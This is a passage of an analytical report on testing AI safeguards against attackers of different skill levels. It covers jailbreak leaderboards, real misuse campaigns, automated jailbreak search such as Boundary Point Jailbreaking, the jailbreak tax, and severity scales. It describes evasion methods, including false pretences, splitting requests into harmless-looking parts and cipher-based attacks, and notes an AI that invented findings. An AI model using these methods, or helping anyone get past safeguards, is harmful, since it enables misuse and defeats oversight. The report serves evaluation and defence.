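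Neither pool produced a success against the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results can't show which is harder to break or whether either would resist the next level of attacker. In June, Franco got some harmful answers from Fable 5 using an adaptive attacker and a different criterion for success.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive attacks they left out can be especially effective against robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. One excluded method was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026 to automate the production of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard therefore tests two levels of skill in choosing static attacks, but no higher levels.

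A combination that works on 70% of the goals in a domain falls below the threshold for a universal jailbreak and counts as a failure, although it might be enough for an attacker with one particular goal. The team also didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate, so some successful jailbreaks may have produced instructions that wouldn't work.

Grading errors can also make the 75% threshold harder to reach, especially in biology, where the automated judges missed 33% of real successes, compared with 11% in cyber. If they missed successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biological goal would score only about 67%. The errors can't be that evenly spread, because the expert's pool contained ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the test was probably stricter in biology than in other domains, which weakens the evidence from finding none for Grok 4.5.

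Independent evidence also suggests that biology was better defended. When the team sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, the providers' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model could answer. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share blocked in every other domain was below 40%, and often zero. Human graders could address the remaining doubt with little effort by regrading the biological answers from combinations that narrowly missed the threshold.

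## Which attackers exist, and how fast their skill becomes cheap

Testing at the top levels takes a lot of time. On the illustrative ladder for a hosted chat model, testing at the specialist team's level would take nearly 90% of the testers' hours. If hardly any real attackers resemble that team, evaluators might do more good by using those hours to test against ordinary attackers.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, raised this objection to adversarial machine learning research as a whole. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then examined some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used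 tricks known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first, so the winning attack may have taken longer to develop.

On this view, attackers pick the method that reaches their goal with the fewest resources and give up if every method takes too many. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. They concede that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for systems that detect network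 intrusions, because outsiders can't see their gradients and can rarely query them.

### Realistic attackers are not always weak

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* whether anyone would want to carry out the attacks researchers were defending against. A common example was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Making such a sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on a real car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which always works and requires no effort or expertise.

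"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real product whose attacker would need to make changes that no human could notice. Well over fifty papers had nevertheless defended against attackers who could make only small changes to a given input. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. They are less skilled than the attackers in those papers but can alter the input far more.

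In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues apply the argument to language models and reach similarly mixed conclusions. They want tests of hosted models to limit the number of queries, because a provider can ban users and repair weaknesses. But they also want attackers to hold long conversations, and they assume that anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it. Long conversations and fine-tuning both make the attacker stronger than in many published tests.

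Their other priority is the whole system, including monitoring and the staff who respond to it. An attack that needs thousands of suspicious messages may work on a model in a laboratory but fail against a provider that suspends the account after fifty. Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, suggesting that other design choices may control the risk even if the model is not robust.

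This is a good argument for testing the complete product and never skipping the lower levels. It may also be an argument against testing at the top levels, depending on who is attacking AI systems and why they use simple methods.

### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

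The group had plenty of resources, but it used simple methods to get the AI's help. Its operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security companies, and they divided the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Most of their hacking tools were open-source. The AI exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check the results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Suspected state groups, criminals and a politically motivated hacker each ran campaigns against several victims. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Some attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials customers use to access a model, so their requests came from someone else's account.

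One Russian espionage group automated an adaptive attack. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group was targeting ordinary security software, but Nasr and colleagues used the same process against defences for language models.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The attackers combined legitimate security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Earlier that month, the agency's chief executive had also attributed the danger to scale rather than new kinds of attack (Martin, 2026,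 *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Most of this evidence supports what Apruzzese and colleagues say about attackers' methods. Attackers got help by using false pretences, splitting requests into harmless-looking parts, using stolen or resold accounts, and choosing models with weak safeguards. Few seem to have needed an advanced jailbreak.

The attackers may have been capable of more than they showed. A state-sponsored group that can get a model's help by lying about its employer has no reason to spend months attacking the model's safeguards. If the developer blocks the lie, an amateur may give up, but the group can hire specialists. The methods seen in real attacks depend partly on how good the defences are, so they are a poor guide to what attackers would do against better ones.

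Attackers can also switch to another model. FAR.AI's chief executive expects misuse to move to open-weight models if every American developer adopts the best existing safeguards, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. An evaluation of one hosted system can't show how much harm its safeguards prevent if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere.

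### Attackers who don't appear in the reports

Threat reports include only attackers who were caught. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in a year, 950 with simple methods and 50 with advanced ones. If the developer catches 40% of the first group and 4% of the second, its records will contain 380 people who used simple methods and 2 who used advanced ones. Advanced attackers would make up 5% of all attackers but only about 0.5% of those in the records.

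These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. Anthropic detected the Chinese group because of its sustained activity, and a more patient group might have escaped notice. Developers also see only the use of their own models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer. The NCSC can learn about such people from their victims, but only if the victims notice the attack.

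The way cases are selected for threat reports can also exaggerate the share of capable attackers. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as notable and novel rather than typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, chosen because they had enough detail to classify, so it probably leaves out people who tried one crude request and left. Threat reports can therefore show that a kind of attacker exists, but they can't show how common it is or rule out kinds they don't mention.

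### Rare attackers and expected harm

Even an accurate count of attackers wouldn't settle where to spend the testing budget, because some attackers can do far more damage than others. A simple estimate for each group is

expected harm per year = N × s × h,

where N is the number of attackers, s is the share who get past the safeguards, and h is the average harm that the model's help adds each time. In this invented example, the attackers want help with either fraud or a catastrophic attack that would cause $10 billion of damage.

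| Attackers (invented) | Number (N) | Get past the safeguards (s) | Added harm per success (h) | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, amateurs | 10,000 | 5% | $2,000 | $1 million |
| Fraud, expert groups | 10 | 80% | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Catastrophe, amateurs | 1,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Catastrophe, expert groups | 2 | 50% | $10 million | $10 million |

For the catastrophic attack, h is $10 billion times how much the model's help raises the chance of success. That increase is 1 in 100,000 for an amateur and 1 in 1,000 for an expert group. The two expert groups are 0.2% of the people attempting a catastrophe but account for 91% of the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the experts' success rate would therefore prevent ten times as much harm as one that halved the amateurs', although amateurs matter more for fraud.

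The answer depends heavily on numbers nobody knows well. If the model's help raised an amateur's chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, amateurs and expert groups would contribute equally. Expert groups would also matter less if they could do nearly as well without the model.

Past incidents help little with these estimates because nobody has yet carried out the kind of attack that dominates the calculation. There are signs that people are trying. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-aided terrorist attack as a credible concern.

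The realism objection is therefore convincing for fraud, spam and most other common crimes, where many small harms add up, but much weaker for biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that has tested its safeguards only against amateurs in those domains has not measured what could be the largest part of the risk. Amateurs are still worth testing against, because they may contribute just as much to the expected harm.

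### How expert methods reach novices

Tests with experts can also help predict what amateurs will do later. Once an expert has turned a method into text others can copy or a program others can run, the next attacker doesn't need the same skill. For example, a public jailbreak broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes. Members of a group can also teach each other. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive cites Cambridge research that found Boko Haram using language models to work on explosives and training its cells to jailbreak the models.

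Shared tools spread whole ways of working among attackers. Anthropic described the Chinese group's largely automated operation in November 2025. By September 2026, it had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Free programs now reproduce much of the software the group built to coordinate its AI agents.

Guru and colleagues scored each of the 832 banned accounts on how concerning its use of AI was, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

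They also found that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in risk (0.28²). Using AI inside a victim's network, and not only to prepare an attack, set the riskiest attackers apart more than skill did. The weak correlation suggests that evaluators can't infer how dangerous an attacker with AI tools will be from how skilled that person is without them. It doesn't prove that skill has stopped mattering, because the scores depend on Anthropic's own judgements and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

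The tools are also becoming more capable. On December 1, 2026, a week after describing current attacks as not novel, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The two NCSC findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns what criminals already use, not what the best models can do. Ordinary attackers will gain the new abilities when they get access to models this capable.

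### Programs that search for jailbreaks

Hacking and jailbreaking take different skills, but programs are taking over some jailbreaking work too. In the 2025 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people still did better than automated search. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a stronger result for automation in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, where they tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method from the AI Security Institute that FAR.AI left out of its leaderboard.

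The Anthropic team ran the method once against the company's classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. The run produced 135 reusable attack texts. The team combined these with 25 harmful biology requests and sent the combinations to three protected Claude models. Depending on the model, 92–100% of the resulting exchanges went unblocked. Most of the 27 other jailbreaks in the study, many of them from experienced red-teamers, almost never got through.

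A rate of 92% measured on 25 requests has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 99%. The measurement also counts every exchange the classifier let through as an evasion, which could include polite refusals from the model. Because Anthropic was testing its own system, the result doesn't show whether an outsider could finish the search before the company noticed and closed the account. It does show that a program can find reusable attacks on a safeguard that stops most attacks written by people.

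Experts still have an advantage. FAR.AI's chief executive believes that people are better than automated search at recognising an idea that will work on many requests, and that the strongest attacks combine human ideas with automated refinement. Automation may therefore make experts more productive while also making novices more capable.

Falling prices can move an attack down the ladder even if nobody publishes it. If an attack costs C today, its price halves every t months, and a weaker attacker has a budget of B, the attack comes within reach after

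t × log₂(C / B) months.

On the illustrative ladder, Level 4 attackers have $20,000 and Level 3 attackers have $1,000. The price of an attack that uses the whole Level 4 budget must fall by a factor of 20, or about 4.3 halvings, before Level 3 attackers can afford it. That takes about 26 months if the price halves every six months, and less than nine if it halves every two. Both rates are invented, and the formula covers only attacks that someone can buy or automate. If someone posts the finished attack online, Level 2 attackers can get it the same day.

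Safeguards also improve, so attacks don't necessarily get easier overall. Breaking the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic now takes a determined expert weeks, according to the notes in The Cognitive Revolution. FAR.AI's chief executive, who spent most of a decade expecting attackers to win, now thinks defenders have the advantage in preventing language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests. None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. That may be because the safeguards worked, because few criminals tried them, or because Anthropic didn't catch those who succeeded.

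### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still receive a worse answer. Some jailbreaks make the model decode a cipher or play a complicated role while it works on the question, which can lead to mistakes. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy.

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, it loses a quarter of its accuracy, which is a jailbreak tax of 25%. If elaborate attacks always carried a high tax, advanced attackers would gain less than their success rates suggest.

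In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues measured part of the tax by training a model to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbreaking it, so they could check the answers without asking for anything dangerous. According to Zhu and colleagues, the loss was close to zero for some attacks and over 90% for others. PAIR and TAP were among the attacks with large losses, so a high success rate for TAP may overstate how much useful help the attacker gets.

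Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, as a real attacker might. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Stronger models were better at following the attacker's complicated instructions and still had enough ability left to answer the question.

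Even 7.7% may overstate how much ability the model loses when a capable attacker jailbreaks it, because that attacker doesn't have to use an average jailbreak. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks relied on ciphers. Some complex ciphers got 52–92% of exchanges past the classifier but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got more than 90% past with a loss of less than 5%, and making it better at evading the classifier didn't make the answers worse. On Opus 4.6 at its highest setting, the loss was only 2%.

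The jailbreak tax may still matter for longer tasks. Jailbreaks generally reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. Small losses in accuracy can compound over many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly 82% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step to 97%, a relative drop of 2%, it will finish correctly only 54% of the time, a relative drop of about 34%.

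The experiments covered one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Still, they are good reason to follow Zhu and colleagues' recommendation that safety cases for the most capable models shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the models much less useful. Evaluators can measure the loss of usefulness instead of guessing it by grading answers for accuracy, as on the illustrative ladder. They also need to repeat the measurement on each new model, because an estimate based on Haiku 4.5 would have greatly overstated the loss for Opus 4.6.

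### When to redefine levels and test again

The illustrative ladder would become outdated just as RAND's categories do. For example, a Level 2 attacker has a folder of 50 public jailbreaks. If evaluators keep using the folder from 2025, they will be testing safeguards against an attacker who no longer exists. If they replace it, they can't tell whether a higher success rate comes from weaker safeguards or better jailbreaks.

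They can separate the two effects by running both versions of the test. Suppose Level 2 attackers achieved 10% of the goals in January. In July, new recruits with the same ability achieve 6% with January's folder of attacks and 22% with a current one. The safeguards have become better at stopping the old attacks, but an attacker who copies current attacks is more than twice as likely to succeed as in January. The developer needs the first comparison to judge its own work and the second to judge the present risk.

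Yearly testing is probably too slow. The Chinese group's way of working took about ten months to spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, so a yearly cycle could have missed the entire change. Tests with copied jailbreaks are cheap enough to run on every new version of a model and whenever a new jailbreak starts circulating. Automated attacks cost more, but a large developer could still run them every few months.

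Specialist teams are too expensive to use that often, so developers could reserve them for major releases, important changes to the safeguards, and new attacks that break comparable systems. For these teams, a list of events that require another test is more useful than a fixed date.

When someone releases a new attack tool, evaluators can also test its effect directly by giving it to a few Level 2 recruits and checking whether they achieve goals that previously only Level 4 attackers could. If they do, the tool belongs in the Level 2 definition, and the developer can no longer rely on the old Level 2 test result.

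## Reporting results by attacker level and acting on them

An evaluator who has tested a system at several attacker levels needs to publish the results so that readers can find the attacker they are worried about, the kind of harm, and the version of the product they use. Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried.

### A filled-in report

The table below uses the five-level illustrative ladder for a hosted chat model. The model and all the figures are invented. Evaluators tested 40 harmful goals in biology and 40 in cyber. Under the ladder's rules, a goal counts as achieved at a level if any of the three runs at that level, or any run at a lower level, achieved it. The developer offers the model through its own service. A partner company also offers it on a platform without the developer's output filter, so the evaluators tested cyber misuse there as well.

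The ladder defines what each attacker knows and can access. These testers had studied biology and computing only at school. A full report would include a second table for attackers who work with a subject specialist. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Attacker (invented) | Average spent per run | Strongest attack tried | Biology, own service | Cyber, own service | Cyber, partner's platform |
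|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Casual user | 1 hour, $0 | Direct requests, reworded by hand | 0 of 40 (0–9%) | 0 of 40 (0–9%) | 2 of 40 (1–17%) |
| 2. Copier | 9 hours, $50 | Public jailbreaks | 0 of 40 (0–9%) | 2 of 40 (1–17%) | 14 of 40 (22–50%) |
| 3. Skilled amateur | 40 hours, $640 | Public jailbreaks, combined and modified | 0 of 40 (0–9%) | 6 of 40 (7–29%) | 25 of 40 (47–76%) |
| 4. Professional | 160 hours, $18,000 | Automated adaptive search | 5 of 40 (5–26%) | 17 of 40 (29–58%) | 33 of 40 (68–91%) |
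| 5. Specialist team | 1,600 hours, $170,000 | Adaptive search designed around each safeguard | 16 of 40 (26–55%) | No test | No test |
| Specialist team, safeguards removed | 100 hours, $5,000 | None needed | 20 of 40 (35–65%) | 36 of 40 (77–96%) | 36 of 40 (77–96%) |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | – | – | 45 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 5 of 500 |

In biology, no attackers from casual users to skilled amateurs achieved any of the goals. A success rate of up to about 9% on similar goals would still be consistent with this result. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the evaluators would need to test about 380 goals without a success.

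Of the three professionals, one achieved four biology goals, another achieved a fifth, and the third achieved none. If the evaluators had hired only the third, the cell would show zero. The confidence interval doesn't account for luck in who is hired, so the report should also give the result of each run.

The evaluators had no money left to hire specialist teams for cyber, so those cells say "No test". Reading them as zeros would be a mistake, because a specialist team can do everything a professional can and should therefore achieve at least 17 of the 40 goals on the developer's own service.

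The row with the safeguards removed shows the most any attacker could get from the model. In biology, the specialist team achieved 16 of the 20 goals the model could help with. The safeguards therefore withheld only a fifth of the useful help from that team, although a success rate of 40% might suggest they withheld more than half.

The partner's platform refuses far fewer harmless requests, but someone who copies jailbreaks can achieve 35% of the cyber goals there, compared with 5% on the developer's own service. The refusal rate for harmless requests and the attacker's success rate belong in the same table because a developer can improve either one by making the other worse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes this approach with a benchmark that measures refusals of both dangerous and safe biology requests. The vast majority of AI use in biology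 is legitimate, according to the paper.

### What one average hides

Researchers in machine-learning security often plot a system's performance against the strength of the attack and call the result a security evaluation curve. For a spam filter, the horizontal axis might show how many words the spammer can change, and the vertical axis the share of spam the filter still catches.

Suppose one spam filter catches 98% of unaltered spam, 60% after five changes to each message and 10% after ten. A second filter catches 93%, 85% and 70% at the same points. If catch rate is plotted against the number of changes, the two curves cross, so which filter is better depends on how much effort spammers make. A test on unaltered spam would favour the first filter, which fails badly under attack. The Resilience Gap from MLCommons (2025) is the drop between two points on such a curve.

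A graded report contains similar information, but its levels are not evenly spaced. A Level 4 attacker is not twice as strong as a Level 2 attacker in the way that ten changed words are twice as many as five. The slope of a line between two levels is therefore meaningless, and a table or separate points would represent the results more accurately. Evaluators can draw a meaningful curve for a single attacker by plotting the success rate against hours or dollars.

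Averaging results across attacker levels loses most of this detail. In a hypothetical example, attackers at Levels 1 to 4 achieve 0%, 0%, 4% and 96% of their goals against one system, and 22%, 24%, 26% and 28% against another. Both systems average 25%, but the first stops nearly everyone except professionals, while the second gives casual users more than a fifth of what they ask for.

An average can also make a model look worse only because evaluators tested it more thoroughly. The 13 attacker results in the filled-in table average 23%. If the evaluators had paid for the two missing tests, and the specialist teams had achieved 30 and 35 goals, the average would have risen to 31%.

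People who compare many models want a ranking, which requires a single number. Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index to help users and decision-makers choose between models, and an average is reasonable for that purpose as long as readers can also get the separate results. Someone deciding whether to release a model that could help with biological weapons needs the result for the relevant attacker level.

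### Proposals for better reports

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closest to proposing a graded report. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations under four principles:

- **Comparability (two recommendations).** Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless prompts. They should also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards.
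- **Deployment (one).** They should report on each major way of offering the model, because safeguards can differ between platforms and access tiers.
- **Change over time (two).** They should specify how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings.
- **Scientific use (two).** They should give vetted researchers trusted access, with extra oversight if this means relaxing the model's restrictions.

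GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results from several parts of the defence into a judgement about whether it is adequate against different threat actors. Those parts include access controls and monitoring, which most current evaluations leave out. Like RAND's security levels, safeguard levels would grade the defence. They could simplify release decisions, but a combined grade hides detail, as an average does, so a developer that publishes one should also publish the results behind it.

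*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more specific about what to disclose. It provides a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist was written for benchmarks, but most of its items also apply to attacks on safeguards. They include the threat model a test concerns, which safeguards were active, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, how many runs they made, and how uncertain the results are.

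Several of *STREAM*'s questions would be useful in a graded report and are easy to forget. Developers should state in advance which results would prove their conclusion wrong. They should also disclose how long their experts had to interpret the results before release, even if it was only two days, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. *STREAM* grades only the reporting, so a good grade doesn't mean the test itself was good.

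FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report results both before and after adding safeguards, and it demonstrated why with four older models. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated each model's knowledge using public chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied.

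| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The last three models look alike if compared only on compliance. But o1 knew much more chemistry, so its safety depended more on its safeguards. The dangerous requests were direct, so this "after" measurement covers only the weakest attacker. A graded report extends the idea by measuring what is left after mitigation at every attacker level.

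### What developers disclose about the attacker

Developers' reports already contain some information about attackers. Anthropic's June 2026 model card for Claude Fable 5 describes an attack by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives similar information.

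These disclosures identify the attacker and the time spent, which is more useful than a percentage alone. But they describe government specialists, so readers can learn little from them about the risk from copied jailbreaks. They can also be hard to reconcile with other statements. Three weeks after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. Both that statement and the institute's success can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but to check this, readers would need to know the share of goals it achieved.

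Google DeepMind has disclosed less in the past. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier comparison of four companies' biological safeguards, found decent evidence of robustness from OpenAI and especially Anthropic. Google DeepMind's report had almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI did not explain what its "filters" were.

Outside testers fill part of the gap. Gray Swan's chemical and biological scores cover 54 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but only at an attack budget of one attempt.

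### Deciding which attacker a safeguard must stop

Developers' frontier safety frameworks, their policies for handling severe risks, are a starting point for deciding which row of the table matters, because they describe the people a dangerous model might help. The wording of these frameworks also matters outside the companies, because new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

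Anterola and colleagues compare Anthropic's two biological thresholds with OpenAI's two. The lower thresholds are similar, as both concern significant help with known weapons for people with some technical expertise. The upper thresholds concern experts and new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's, CB-2, includes "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. OpenAI's also applies if the model can do all the engineering or synthesis work without human help.

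According to *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's benchmark, by July 2026 Anthropic had applied the safeguards for its lower threshold to Claude Opus 4.8 but judged that the model did not reach CB-2. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.5 as reaching its lower threshold. Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but added precautionary safeguards to both. Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier warning level.

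These judgements leave room for interpretation. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 below CB-2 while conceding that many models already provide "significant help" if the threshold's wording is taken "at face value". The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, also finds cyber thresholds challenging to set and evaluate, even though every member's framework covers advanced cyber threats (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

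These thresholds leave out the attacker's skill at jailbreaking, so a developer has to get from a threshold to an attacker level in steps:

1. Test the model without safeguards to find out which people it would significantly help.
2. Estimate how much jailbreaking skill, access, time and money those people could plausibly have, including jailbreaks they could copy or buy.
3. Choose the level on the ladder that matches or exceeds this estimate, and the highest success rate that would be acceptable there.
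4. Run the test, and compare the top of the confidence interval with the limit.

In the filled-in example, suppose the model would help biology graduates make known weapons. The developer expects few of them to be better at jailbreaking than a skilled amateur, so it requires a success rate below 10% at Level 3. The safeguards pass, with a result of 0–9%. If a later model could help expert-backed teams make new weapons, the developer might have to require the same limit at Level 5, where the current safeguards would fail by a wide margin.

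Suppose the developer requires less than 20% at Level 2 for cyber. Its own service passes (interval 1–17%), but the partner's platform fails (22–50%). The developer could require the partner to install the missing filter, restrict the platform to customers who prove their identity, or stop offering the model there. Without separate results for the two deployments, it wouldn't know where to act.

The European Union's AI Act has placed obligations on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. An accompanying Code of Practice includes a chapter on safety and security, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a safety framework template based mainly on that chapter. METR does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a developer that completes it still has to justify its choice of attacker.

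### Scoring a single jailbreak

Graded tests are slow, but new jailbreaks can appear at any time. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took a leading model offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. US officials then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

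According to CNAS, Anthropic called the problem a potential narrow jailbreak, while the administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only a static attack, meaning one that doesn't adapt to the filter.

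Both sides agreed that the jailbreak worked but disagreed about how much it mattered, and there was no common scale for measuring that. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model's output is at expert level, or significantly speeds up experts |
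| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The technique takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public or very easy to find |

The last two axes grade the attacker. A jailbreak that anyone can find online and use on the first try is within reach of a Level 2 copier. One that specialists take months to discover and then keep confidential may be out of reach for everyone below Level 5. The scale also separates hacking expertise, which counts under capability gain, from skill with language models, which counts under ease of weaponisation, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other.

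Scorers add up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level represents a risk several times greater than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0. They may raise the calculated level, for example if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

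Anthropic uses a real software flaw, Log4Shell, to show how the score depends on the date. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone did the same today, the gain would be zero even though the model behaved the same way, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it also means that scores can fall while attackers as a whole become more capable. When someone releases an open-weight model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, jailbreaks that unlock the same skills in better-protected models add less to what attackers can already do, so their scores drop. Scores can also rise, for instance when a secret technique leaks. A published score therefore needs a date and a description of the tools that scorers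 compared the jailbreak with.

Adding up the scores on the four axes causes the same problem as the Common Criteria's points. A powerful jailbreak that only specialists can find may get the same total as a weaker one that anyone can copy, but the two need different responses. Publishing the four scores next to the total would largely solve this.

CNAS proposes a different set of axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the released content is, how many people can obtain the technique, and how deep the jailbreak goes. Depth separates jailbreaks that work only in a single exchange from those that last through a long task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, and the Fable 5 card suggests that it needs one, because the AI Security Institute took days instead of hours to extend a jailbreak from single exchanges to agentic tasks.

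CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce and assess each reported jailbreak. Developers have an interest in low scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that AI laboratories listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

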